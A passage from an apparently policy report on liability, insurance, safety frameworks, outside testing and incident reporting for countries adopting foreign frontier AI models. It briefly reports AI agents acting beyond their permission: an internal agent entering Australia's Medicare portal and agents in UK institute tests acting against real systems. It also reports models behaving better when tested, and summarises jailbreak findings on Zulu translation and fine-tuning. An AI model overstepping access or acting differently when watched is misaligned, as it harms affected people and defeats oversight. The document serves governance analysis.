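In September 2022, the European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive, for cases in which victims have to prove fault. Under the proposal, which the Commission later withdrew, courts could have ordered AI providers to produce evidence and, in some circumstances, presumed that the fault had caused the harm (Digital Policy Alert, *European Commission officially withdrew proposal for a Directive*).

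The European Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposed AI Liability Directive because it saw "no foreseeable agreement", and formally withdrew it in October. *EU Commission confirms ditching of AI liability and patents proposals* (Kroet, 2025) reports that some lawmakers and governments tried to save it. But the European Parliament's internal market committee had considered it premature and unnecessary, according to the Parliament's *AI liability directive*. *EU Commission Confirms that SEP Regulation, AI Liability Directive are Officially Scrapped* (IPWatchdog, 2025) adds that Commissioner Virkkunen thought the directive would have led to different rules in different countries.

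American pressure may have contributed. Vice President JD Vance criticised European AI regulation at a summit in Paris just before the announcement, but Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) points out that the proposal was already in trouble.

The clinic's patients lose little from the withdrawal, because the product liability directive gives them similar help. A job applicant whom a model rejected because of her ethnicity loses more. She cannot bring a product liability claim for discrimination alone, so she has to rely on other law, without the help in proving fault that the withdrawn proposal would have given her.

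### Japan's older rule

Japan's Product Liability Act of 1994 covers only movable goods, so software counts as a product only when it is built into one. If a Japanese hospital buys an infusion pump with a faulty AI model inside, an injured patient can sue the pump's maker under strict liability. If the pump is foreign, the patient can sue the importer, whom the Act treats as a manufacturer. If the hospital uses the same model over the internet, the patient has to prove that the developer was negligent.

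The Japanese Act is broader in that it also covers damage to a company's property. Japan could extend the Act to software to deal with frontier models, but it would also need to say who is responsible for an online service from abroad, because "importer" would be no clearer there than in Europe.

The EU's new rules also apply in one place outside the Union, Northern Ireland, which must adopt them by the same deadline, according to CMS's *Transposition Time*. A patient in Belfast may therefore have a claim that a patient in London does not.

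### Collecting the money abroad

If the patients win a judgment against an Irish subsidiary in Portugal or Poland, they can use it to seize the subsidiary's assets in Dublin, because EU countries enforce one another's civil judgments almost automatically. Most other countries that adopt foreign models have no similar arrangement with a country where a developer has assets.

The main global treaty is the *Convention on the Recognition and Enforcement of Foreign Judgments* (2019), from the Hague Conference on Private International Law (HCCH). Its members must enforce one another's civil judgments without rehearing the cases, if those judgments meet certain conditions. HCCH (2026) counted 33 members when the treaty took effect for Andorra in June. They are the EU and all its countries except Denmark, plus Ukraine, Uruguay, the United Kingdom, Albania, Montenegro and Andorra. The United States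 signed in 2022 but has not ratified, and China is not on HCCH's published list of members.

American ratification might not help the patients much. The treaty covers an injury judgment only if the act that directly caused the harm took place in the country whose court gave the judgment. The developer would argue that the act took place in California, because it trained and updated the model there. A judgment can also qualify if the claim arose from the work of the developer's local branch, but a separate subsidiary does not count as a branch. The judgment may also be enforceable if the developer defends the case without objecting to the court's jurisdiction, but its lawyers will be careful to object.

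The treaty excludes privacy, defamation and intellectual property, all common subjects of AI lawsuits. Courts may also refuse to enforce any award beyond the victim's actual loss, such as punitive damages.

Without the treaty, the patients depend on the law of each American state. California enforces foreign damages awards, but its courts first check that the foreign court had jurisdiction over the defendant and gave it a fair hearing. A large award will get close scrutiny. In 2011, a court in Ecuador ordered Chevron to pay billions of dollars for oil pollution. In 2014, an American judge found that the plaintiffs' lawyers had obtained the judgment by fraud and barred them from enforcing it in the United States. China enforces foreign judgments under treaties with particular countries or on the basis of reciprocity.

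### Dividing a loss of €100 million

The table compares what each party would bear in the clinic's case, assuming the clinic was negligent. It leaves out legal costs and the clinic's other debts.

| Arrangement (€ million) | Patients | Clinic | Developer | Insurer | Fund |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the clinic is liable | 94.8 | 5 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| The developer is liable to patients and pays | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
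| Only the clinic is liable, but must carry €20 million of insurance | 74.8 | 5 | 0.2 | 20 | 0 |
| Only the clinic is liable, and a fund pays up to €60 million | 34.8 | 5 | 0.2 | 0 | 60 |
| Both the insurance and the fund | 14.8 | 5 | 0.2 | 20 | 60 |

In the first row, the clinic goes bankrupt and each patient receives €10,400 of the €200,000 they lost. Direct liability makes the largest difference, and a frontier developer could afford to pay. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reports that Anthropic has $131 billion on hand, more than a thousand times the loss. But if the patients cannot enforce their judgment against the developer, they each receive only €10,400, as in the first row.

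A country can make insurance a condition of a clinic's licence, just as most countries require car owners to be insured. Compulsory insurance requires nothing of the developer. Its value depends on the amount of cover and on whether insurers will sell it.

The EU directive allows countries to set up a fund to compensate victims when no one is liable or the liable company is insolvent, preferably without using public money. If a country spends €1 billion a year on AI, a 1% levy on those purchases would raise €10 million annually, so building a €60 million fund would take six years.

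The compensation system for oil tanker spills is a good precedent. Under international treaties, the tanker's owner is strictly liable up to a limit and must carry insurance. Above that limit, an international fund pays, using money from companies that receive oil by sea. Countries that import oil can therefore raise the money at home, without taxing foreign producers. An AI fund could likewise collect from local businesses that buy model access, but careful and careless developers would then have the same costs.

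### What insurers cover and exclude

Insurers in the United States have started to exclude AI from ordinary policies. In January 2026, the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard wording for the industry, introduced three optional clauses for general liability insurance, which pays when a business injures someone or damages property. The broadest excludes bodily injury, property damage and harms such as defamation that arise from generative AI, according to Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026).

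By April, Chubb, Travelers, AIG and other large insurers had filed to use these clauses or their own versions. *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (Rosanes, 2026) cites a review that found 2,369 exclusion records in force across 49 states by mid-year. The review counted regulatory filings, which are a poor measure of how many customers have lost cover.

Some exclusions go further. *AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies* (Dubose and Van Houten, 2026) quotes one that applies to claims "in any way involving any actual or alleged use of generative artificial intelligence". An insurer could try to use that wording to deny the clinic's claim even if a doctor set the wrong dose and a model only typed the letter.

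Other insurance policies may still pay. Fenwick, an American law firm, writes that cyber insurance could cover a data breach involving AI, and that insurance for technology companies' errors could cover a software failure. A few insurers sell cover specifically for AI, and Munich Re has done so since 2018. But Rosanes (2026), in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*, found no state-approved American product that replaces the cover the new clauses remove. Alana McMullin, a lawyer, told Insurance Journal that she expects some insurers to charge extra for the risk instead of excluding it.

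Developers also have trouble getting enough cover. In 2025, OpenAI reportedly had up to $300 million of insurance for emerging AI risks, though one person said that figure was too high (Insurance Journal, 2025). Anthropic has warned investors that even the whole insurance industry may be unable to cover a severe incident (EconoTimes, *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity*, 2026). Anthropic's insurance also did not cover the full cost of its $1.5 billion copyright settlement (Sellers, *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, 2026).

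Insurers can handle a large loss at one company more easily than losses at many companies from the same mistake. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon said they cannot afford "a systemic, correlated, aggregated risk", according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic plan to use investor funds to settle multibillion dollar lawsuits*. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 clinics for €20 million each, and each has a 0.1% chance of a full claim in a year. The insurer expects to pay €20 million a year. If the clinics' accidents are independent, it will rarely have more than a few claims at once. If all the clinics use one model and a bad update causes a full claim at each, it owes €20 billion.

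If insurers refuse to sell cover, a law that requires clinics that use AI to buy it will either fail or in effect ban them from using AI. A government can share the risk by covering losses above a set amount. Britain did something similar for terrorism in 1993, when it agreed to back Pool Re, a reinsurer that the industry had set up after bombings in London made ordinary cover hard to get.

### Would liability make models safer?

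Liability can also prevent accidents by making the developer pay for risks it could have reduced. Suppose extra tests would cost €2 million and cut the chance of the dosing accident from 5% to 1%. They would be worth the cost because they would reduce the expected loss by 4% of €100 million, or €4 million. A developer that is liable for the whole loss has a reason to run them. If the contract caps its liability at €200,000, the tests would save it only 4% of that, or €8,000. The clinic would save at most €200,000, and it cannot run the developer's tests.

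Another advantage of liability is that the government does not need to know which tests to require. The developer, which knows the most about the model, chooses them.

Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell argued in 2010 that product liability is often not worth its high legal costs for widely sold products, because regulation and the fear of losing customers already encourage safety. That argument is weaker for adopter countries, which have little regulatory power over developers and where a buyer such as a clinic cannot easily tell a well-tested model from a badly tested one. But developers do care about their reputation, and a lawsuit in a small country may add little to that incentive.

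The threat of damages is too small a deterrent for catastrophes, because a company with $131 billion can lose no more than that, even if it causes a trillion-dollar disaster. Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, proposed in 2024 that courts add punitive damages in smaller cases where a much worse outcome was possible, so that developers pay for the danger before a catastrophe happens. An adopter country would struggle to use this approach because foreign courts often refuse to enforce punitive awards.

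Liability also works badly when harm is spread thinly or hard to trace. If a million people each lose €20, few will sue, though a consumer group may be able to sue for them. If criminals use an unknown model to attack a hospital, the hospital does not know which developer to blame. Countries have solved a similar problem for hit-and-run accidents with funds that pay victims when the police cannot find the driver. A fund like this for AI harm would compensate victims but would not make untraced developers more careful.

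Local firms that deploy foreign models are easy to find and sue. Hacker and colleagues see this as a strength, because private lawsuits can enforce a country's rules on deployers without foreign help. They also note that deployers want developers to share the liability. It is fair to make a clinic pay for failing to check doses, but the clinic cannot fix a flaw in the model. If a public clinic is held liable for such a flaw, taxpayers pay for the developer's mistake.

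The EU directive does not fully solve this problem. Suppose the clinic had bought its dosing tool from a Dutch software company that built it on the American model. The patients could sue either company for the full €100 million, and would probably choose the Dutch one because it is easier to reach. The Dutch company could then try to recover the money from the developer. The directive's ban on caps protects the injured patients, but a €200,000 cap in the contract between the two companies might still limit what the Dutch company recovers. A country could ban caps on claims like the Dutch company's, though developers might respond by raising prices or refusing to supply small medical software companies.

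## How far can a country rely on safety promises and tests made abroad?

An adopter country cannot inspect most frontier models where they are built, and its citizens may never collect damages from a foreign developer. It therefore has to take much of a model's safety on trust. It can rely on the developer's promises, on laws in Europe or the United States, or on tests by people outside the developer.

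### The promises made in Seoul

In May 2024 the British and South Korean governments persuaded 16 AI companies to sign the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. The signatories included firms from the United States, China and the UAE, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit*, and four more joined later. Each promised to assess the risks of its frontier models, decide in advance what level of risk would be intolerable, and publish a safety framework explaining how it would stay below that level. Each also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not do so.

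The promises covered users everywhere, which made them attractive to countries with no AI law of their own, but there was no penalty for breaking them. By November 2025, eight of the 20 signatories, including all three Chinese ones, had not published a framework, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). One of the three, Zhipu (now Z.ai), still had no framework in June 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026).

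The twelve companies that did publish frameworks kept a lot of discretion over what they would do. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the documents on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34%, Cohere came last with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%. Many companies wrote that they "may consider" a serious step such as pausing development, which commits them to nothing. Several measured risk relative to their competitors, so one company's lower standards could give the others a reason to lower theirs.

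These scores are low partly because nuclear operators have had decades to write their procedures, as Stelling and colleagues acknowledge. A company may also behave better than its documents require. But *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) cites a study which found that companies had kept earlier voluntary commitments inconsistently. They did best on measures such as watermarking AI-generated content and worst on protecting model weights from theft. Protecting weights matters more to an adopter country than watermarking does, because thieves could use stolen weights against anyone.

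In the July 2026 edition of the AI Safety Index, a panel of seven experts gave Anthropic a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failing grades (Axios, *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, 2026). The grades average personal judgements, so the gap between a C and a C+ means little. More importantly, the panel found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models became too dangerous. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) reported similar findings from the index's December 2025 edition.

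### Anthropic's pause commitment

Anthropic's case is the best documented. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* reports that Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, committed it to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic dropped that pledge when it replaced the policy on 24 February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive said unilateral commitments made no sense while competitors were "blazing ahead".

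Anthropic (2026) also gave a technical reason. It had expected tests to show clearly when a model crossed a danger threshold, but they often did not. Its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue that the risk is low, but passing them does not prove that the risk is high. Anthropic added that governments had been slow to act and that one company might be unable to provide the strongest safeguards alone. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of what its competitors do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic also promises to publish a risk report every three to six months, with outside review in some circumstances.

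This argument has some merit. If Anthropic had paused alone, adopter countries would have kept using models from less careful companies. Before it changed, the old policy also led Anthropic to switch on stronger filters in May 2025 against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons. Those filters make people safer in every country.

But the promise to pause was the only one meant for a situation where keeping it would be expensive, and Anthropic withdrew it as that situation came closer. A government in Nairobi or Lima that had counted on the pledge had no say in the decision. By 26 May, Anthropic had revised the policy three more times, to version 3.3. An adopter country should read a safety framework as a statement of the company's current intentions. If it needs a particular promise to last, it should put that promise in a contract or a law.

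### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is also voluntary, but developers' duties under the AI Act are binding. A developer can follow the Code to show that it meets those duties, and one that refuses to sign must show compliance in some other way. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark of language models for the German public sector, reports that Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI have signed, Meta has declined, and xAI has accepted only the chapter on safety and security.

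The safety chapter applies to models with systemic risk in the narrower EU sense. A signatory must write a safety framework and, for each such model, a report on its tests and remaining risks, and send both to the AI Office. The transparency chapter requires separate technical documents, which the company must keep for at least ten years and show to the AI Office and downstream users on request, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

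A ministry in Ghana has no right to the full reports. It may get a summary, because signatories to the Code have agreed to publish one where that is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. Even the full reports might leave out what Ghana most needs to know, since developers only have to assess risks at EU level.

So far, outsiders can learn little from a company's signature. *MÖVE* scored 39 models on how openly their developers document them, and signatories averaged 27.6, compared with 26.3 for the rest. Signatories explained the use of their models better but disclosed less about training data and computing, partly because non-signatories released more open-weight models, which need more public documentation. The comparison does not cover what companies tell the AI Office in confidence.

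### Three American state laws

California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks. Before releasing a frontier model, they must also publish a report summarising their assessments of catastrophic risk and the role of outside testers, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) contrasts this public disclosure with the EU's rules, under which companies disclose directly to regulators.

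An official in Nairobi can read these documents as easily as one in Sacramento, though the company may black out trade secrets and security details. Under the California Legislature's *SB 53*, however, developers send summaries of the risks from their internal use of models only to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Those summaries might have interested Australian officials, since the agent that entered their country's Medicare portal was an internal model.

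*What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* explains that the law concerns catastrophes, meaning single incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve help with weapons of mass destruction, serious crime by a model acting on its own, or a loss of control. The victims do not have to be Californian. But the definition would not cover a bad update that stopped Kenya's payment system for a month, however much it cost. Only California's attorney general can sue, for up to $1 million per violation.

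New York amended its RAISE Act to follow much the same model, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027. The law firm Akerman points out that neither state has a clear way to verify that a developer follows its own framework.

Illinois tried to fix that when it became the third state with such a law (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). Its Senate Bill 315, signed in July 2026, requires large developers to undergo an independent audit every year, which California and New York do not (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*). The law also has rules on the auditors' access and on publishing the results (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*).

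A published audit would be more useful to a foreign government than anything it gets from California, because an outsider will have seen the developer's records. However, the auditor checks whether the developer followed its own framework. If the framework says the developer "may consider" a pause, it can pass the audit by considering one, even if it doesn't pause. The audit requirement also doesn't start until 1 January 2028, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*.

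| Source | Whose safety it covers | What a foreign government can read | Who can act on a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments | Everyone's | Frameworks, where companies published them | Nobody |
| EU Code of Practice | People in the EU | Summaries, in some cases | The European Commission, under the AI Act |
| California and New York laws | Anyone's, but only in a catastrophe | Frameworks and reports, with parts blacked out | State authorities |
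| Illinois law | Anyone's, but only in a catastrophe | Frameworks, reports and, from 2028, audit results | State authorities |

Adopter countries have no say in whether these laws survive. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. A country can partly protect itself by requiring any developer that sells there to hand over the documents it already prepares for California or Brussels. This is little extra work for the developer, so it is unlikely to leave the market because of the requirement, and the duty would remain even if the American law no longer applied.

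### Do EU rules protect users elsewhere?

The Brussels effect is the influence of EU rules on conduct outside Europe. It can happen because other countries copy the law or because companies find it easier to follow one set of rules everywhere. Siegmann and Anderljung (2022) tentatively predicted that both would happen with parts of the AI Act.

Few countries have copied the EU's AI Act. CEPA's *Burying the Brussels Effect* names Peru as the exception and says only Canada and Brazil were drafting similar frameworks. Schwab and colleagues found that none of the other jurisdictions they studied had adopted the EU's class of general-purpose models by name, though several had borrowed its category of high-risk systems. Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, contrasts the Brussels effect with a theory in which the Act is one approach among several and regulators learn from each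 other.

Schwab and colleagues cite Christoph, who compares the AI Act with the GDPR. To comply with the GDPR, companies rebuilt the systems that store and process data, and after that a weaker second system for other countries would have saved them nothing. With AI, Christoph argues, the expensive part is the model, which can be the same everywhere, so a thinner set of documents for other countries costs little extra. About six months before Christoph, Iradukunda expected the Code's safeguards to reach everyone, because customising the model for each market would be expensive.

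Who is right depends on the safeguard. *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025) lists the Code's examples, and they sit in different places.

| Safeguard | Where it sits | Does a user in Peru get it? |
|---|---|---|
| Removing dangerous material from the training data | In the model | Yes |
| Training the model to refuse harmful requests | In the model | Yes, though it may work less well in some languages |
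| Filtering questions and answers | On the developer's servers | Only if the developer runs the filter for Peru |
| Limiting access to vetted users | In the developer's sales rules | Only if the same rules apply in Peru |

This table omits the test report because it is a document, and Christoph is right that a developer can keep it in Europe. Iradukunda is right about the first two rows. A developer has good reasons to apply the same filters and access limits to everyone, because a criminal in Lima can attack a bank in Madrid, and a European can pretend to be in Peru. Those reasons are weaker for safeguards that protect only the user, such as a filter for bad medical advice. Christoph also makes an exception for frontier models, for which EU rules may eventually require changes to the model itself.

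A government can test whether a model answers differently in different countries. Its officials could send the same 500 questions from an account in Lima and one in Madrid and compare the answers.

### Three weeks with a model

Outside testers do not share the developer's interest in a good result, but they depend on the developer for time and access. METR, an American non-profit that tests how well models work on their own, had about three weeks in 2025 to evaluate OpenAI's o3 before its release. The EU Code suggests at least 20 working days, or about four weeks, for most evaluations. Britain's AI Security Institute tests only models that companies choose to submit, and it has no legal power to require changes.

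Testers' access to a model matters as much as their time with it. A "black-box" tester sends the model questions and sees the answers, much as a customer does, while a "white-box" tester can also study what happens inside it. If a model recognises a test and behaves better than usual, a black-box tester may be unable to tell. Apollo Research, a British company that tests models for deception, argued in June 2026 that evaluators need deeper, white-box access to keep up with the risk of people losing control of a model.

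A test that finds a danger is better evidence than one that finds none. Testers spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards before its release, yet American officials heard of a way around them within three days of the release.

A foreign regulator can judge how much to trust a test only if the report explains how the testers worked. Christoph (2026), in *The EU's Real AI Leverage*, proposes that every report state the exact version of the model, the access the testers had, the methods they used to draw out its abilities, the statistics they applied and the dangers they looked for. An Australian regulator, for example, could then decide whether to accept the result or repeat the test. Each country would remain free to set its own safety standard. But Christoph also warns that there are few qualified evaluators, and a common reporting format would not fix that shortage.

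### How countries rely on each other for medicines and aircraft

Recognition means accepting another country's tests, certificates or supervision in place of one's own. Medicine regulators do this routinely. Since January 2024, Britain's regulator has had a fast procedure for medicines already approved in Australia, Canada, the EU, Japan, Singapore, Switzerland or the United States. The regulator can decide a simple case in 60 days because it does not repeat the whole assessment. It still issues its own licence, which it can refuse or later withdraw.

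A country that relies on foreign tests also checks whatever is different at home. A pill that keeps for three years in Helsinki may spoil much sooner in Manila, so regulators in hot countries ask for tests at higher temperatures and humidity.

Aviation shows how relying on foreign safety checks can go wrong. Countries generally accept an aircraft's safety certificate from the manufacturer's home country, so Indonesia and Ethiopia relied on American certification of the Boeing 737 MAX. The American authority had left much of the certification work to Boeing employees. Two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. After the second, China grounded the aircraft on 11 March and the EU on 12 March, while the United States waited until 13 March. European officials then ran their own flight tests and let the plane return in January 2021, about two months after the Americans did.

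Those countries could act before the original regulator because they had kept the power to do so. The case also shows why it matters how much of the work the foreign authority did itself. For frontier AI, the authority often does very little, since the developer runs most of the tests.

A bigger problem with applying this approach to AI is that a medicine regulator relies on another regulator's approval, but neither the EU nor California approves frontier models before release. An adopter country can therefore recognise evidence about a model, but has no foreign licence to recognise. A model, unlike a tablet, can also change overnight when its developer updates it, so the country must tie its acceptance to a particular version.

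*International Governance through Domestic Law in the Forthcoming UK Frontier AI Bill* (Caputo, Belfield and colleagues, 2024) proposed something close to the medicines approach for a law the British government was then preparing. Britain would rely on credible assurances from foreign regulators where it could, but keep the power to act directly to prevent harm in an emergency. The law would cover only companies whose systems could foreseeably do Britain serious harm. Britain would also offer free evaluations to developers of open-weight models to encourage them to take part.

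The main objection to the proposal is that few foreign regulators can give such assurances yet. Caputo and colleagues accept that no state can create a system of mutual assurance alone. Britain has not passed the proposed law. In October 2026 its government proposed a power to inspect foreign AI companies, which resembles the emergency half of the plan but does not provide for recognising foreign regulators' assurances.

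The EU could make recognition more useful to poorer countries. Since 2004 its medicines agency has been able to assess products meant only for use outside the Union, and in 2015 it gave a favourable opinion on a malaria vaccine for African children. If the AI Office had a similar task and more staff, it could examine risks that a report written for Europe leaves out.

### What a small institute should test itself

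Testing whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon requires rare experts, secret information and sometimes a laboratory, and the answer is the same in every country. A national institute with 20 staff should read other people's results on such dangers instead of testing for them, and spend its time on things that foreign testers have no reason to check.

**Local languages.** In 2023, Zheng-Xin Yong, Cristina Menghini and Stephen Bach translated 520 harmful requests into Zulu. GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 53% of them, compared with less than 1% of the same requests in English. Developers have improved their models since then, but a country whose language has few speakers online should not assume that developers have tested their models in that language.

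The institute can test whether the model refuses harmful requests in the local language by sending it 300 of them and having fluent speakers grade the answers. At two minutes per answer, the grading takes ten hours. If the model refuses all 300, the institute can be 95% confident that it would answer fewer than about 1% of similar requests. (If the true rate were 1%, the chance of seeing no failures would be 0.99^300, or about 5%.) The result holds only for requests like those in the test, so a clever attacker may still find others that the model answers.

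A foreign tester will not know how local infrastructure, such as the national tax portal, works. The institute can build a copy of the portal, with invented records, and let a model try to break in. If the model succeeds, the government can repair the portal without needing anything from the developer.

The copy must be on a network the model cannot leave. In July 2026 Britain's institute disclosed that agents in its tests had taken unauthorised actions against real systems and people. Schwab and colleagues report that the institute recorded 19 such events in ten test runs. Because even a well-funded institute can lose control of a test, a small one should start with models it can run on isolated machines, which in practice means open-weight models.

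**Safeguards after fine-tuning.** A developer tests the model it releases, but a hospital may use a version that a local integrator has trained further. Xiangyu Qi and colleagues showed in 2023 that further training can weaken safeguards by accident. When they fine-tuned a small Llama 2 model on ordinary, harmless instructions, the share of harmful requests it answered rose from 0.3% to 16%. The institute can run the same requests on the model before and after the integrator's changes. The integrator operates in the country, so the government can require it to cooperate.

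Schwab and colleagues found that few adopter countries ask for the more informative tests. Only four provisions in their mapping concern whether people can stop or override a system, and three of those come from New South Wales. Only two, from the EU and Britain, cover how much a model adds to what a person could do without it.

### The institutes in Australia, Singapore and Canada

Australia's government announced its AI Safety Institute in November 2025 with A$29.9 million in funding. The institute has begun testing frontier systems and has finished a project on the risks of several AI agents acting together, according to the government's *AI Consumer safety priorities*. The announcement gives no test results. The institute has no enforcement powers, so it needs a developer's consent to see anything that an ordinary customer cannot.

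Singapore gave the job to an existing research centre at Nanyang Technological University, which the government had set up in 2022 with S$50 million. Singapore has concentrated on methods that others can use. Its AI Verify toolkit names specific technical attacks, which few governments' toolkits do, and a 2026 starter kit helps companies test applications built on language models. Both are voluntary. In late 2024, a government agency brought together people from nine Asian countries to look for cultural bias in four models. They found more of it in regional languages than in English, a weakness that a tester in San Francisco would probably miss.

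Canada launched its AI safety institute, now called the Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science institute, in November 2024 with C$50 million over five years. A Canadian expert told Schwab and colleagues that one body runs academic research and another does work the government requests. The national research council was still advertising for people to evaluate frontier models, so much of the money has gone to research rather than to testing models on sale. Developers take part in government evaluations by agreement.

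None of the three institutes can order developers to fix the problems it finds. Australia may be the first to change this, if its planned regulator can use the institute's findings to enforce the new safety duties. In the meantime, an institute can give its results to a domestic body that can act on them. If it finds that a model answers dangerous requests in Malay, a bank supervisor can tell banks to add a filter, and a ministry can refuse to buy the model until the developer improves it.

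The institute can also send the test results to the AI Office in Brussels. Iradukunda suggests that countries share their records of serious incidents with the Office, which has the power to act on them. The same could work for test results, particularly if the institute uses the Code's categories of harm. The Office has no duty to follow up on results from Nairobi, but it is more likely to do so if the weakness they reveal also affects Europeans.

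## How would a country learn of a serious AI incident and respond to it?

Tests will not catch every dangerous fault, so a government also needs to hear quickly when something goes wrong. OpenAI took 83 days to tell Australia about the Medicare intrusion, and Australia is only now planning a law that would require such a warning.

### The four parts of a reporting duty

For a reporting duty to work, it must specify who receives the report, what event triggers it, the deadline, and the consequence of not reporting. Schwab and colleagues use these four requirements as a test. The GDPR meets all four for leaks of personal data. A company must tell the data protection authority within 72 hours of learning of a leak that puts people at risk, and the authority can fine it if it does not.

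If a reporting law doesn't say who should receive a warning, the developer may send it to an inbox that nobody monitors. If the law is vague about which events must be reported, the developer can decide that an event was not serious. If there is no deadline, it can wait until its own investigation is over. If there is no consequence for staying silent, it has little reason to accept the embarrassment of reporting.

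Schwab and colleagues found 27 provisions on reporting serious incidents in the twenty jurisdictions they studied. Nineteen state no consequence for failing to report, and only three set both a deadline and a consequence. Two of those three are in EU law, and the third covers Brazilian courts that use generative AI.

Contrary to their argument, a company can breach a duty that has no stated period. The GDPR requires companies to tell the people affected by a serious leak "without undue delay", without specifying a number of hours, and regulators have fined companies that failed to do so. A specific number would still leave less to argue about.

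### Would any of these laws warn a foreign government?

| Law | Who gets the report | Trigger | Deadline | Penalty for silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | The EU country where the incident happened | Death, serious harm to health, disruption of critical infrastructure and similar harm from a high-risk AI system | 2, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm | Fines |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | The AI Office | A serious incident with a model in the EU's systemic-risk class | "Without undue delay" | Fines |
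| California | The state's Office of Emergency Services | Catastrophic harm, death or injury from stolen weights or loss of control, or dangerous deception of the developer | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Up to $1 million |
| New York, from January 2027 | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The same as in California | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million |
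| India | CERT-In, the national cyber response team | Any of 20 kinds of cyber incident | 6 hours | Punishment under the Information Technology Act |

Suppose a frontier model attacks a water company in Peru without human supervision, and 60 people die. *California SB 53* (2025) requires the developer to report this to the state within 15 days of discovering it. California may pass the report to its own legislature, governor and agencies or to the federal government. The law does not mention foreign governments, and it exempts the reports from public-records requests. Peru would have to wait for the US federal government to inform it, or for an anonymised yearly summary.

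If more people are in imminent danger, the developer has 24 hours to warn an appropriate authority "with jurisdiction". Peruvian police have jurisdiction over deaths in Peru, so a lawyer could argue that the developer must warn them. But the legislators probably had American authorities in mind, and no court has ruled on the question.

New York's law is more useful to Peru. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) calls the 72-hour reporting deadline a marked departure from California's. The clock starts once the developer has facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident occurred, so the developer cannot wait for certainty. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* also lets the state share reports with "other governmental entities" at its discretion, and does not require these to be American. A foreign government could write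 to the New York office now and ask to receive the reports.

Neither state law would have required a report about the Medicare portal, because the agent injured nobody and caused far less than a billion dollars in damage. The Californian law would also have given little protection to an OpenAI employee who wanted to warn Australia directly. It protects safety staff who report concerns to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues, but not to foreign officials.

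Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires developers to report to the country that suffered the harm, if that country is in the EU. If a high-risk system that controls traffic lights causes a fatal crash in Portugal, its developer has to tell Portugal within ten days. The first report can be incomplete, but the developer must not alter the system in a way that hides the cause before telling the authority. Portugal must act within seven days of the report and tell the Commission immediately. But the article covers only high-risk systems, and it leaves deaths caused by AI medical devices to the separate law on those devices. The EU has also postponed its main rules on high-risk systems until at least December 2027, so Article 73 may have little to apply to before then.

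Article 55 of the EU AI Act covers the models themselves. It sets no reporting deadlines, but the Code of Practice sets them for its signatories. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* lists them: two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. The developer then sends an update every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident, but none of these reports go to Peru.

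In India, the victim of an incident usually reports it. CERT-In's *Directions under sub-section (6) of section 70B of the Information Technology Act* (2022) require companies and public bodies to report an incident within six hours of noticing it or being told about it. The list of reportable incidents includes unauthorised access and attacks on AI systems, but not a model giving a patient the wrong dose. A rule like this would not have revealed the intrusion in Australia, because Services Australia had not noticed it. But the agency would have had to tell the national team on the day its staff saw OpenAI's e-mail, about a week before the team actually found out.

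So an affected government outside the EU has no right to a warning under any of these laws. To get that right, it needs a duty to report incidents in its own law, as Australia plans, or an incident clause in a contract.

### The same fault in four models

Suppose four developers' models all misread a new date format in a country's prescription database. Each developer hears of two or three patients who got a drug on the wrong day, assumes the cause was a local mistake and reports nothing. An official who could see all ten cases would notice that they involve the same database.

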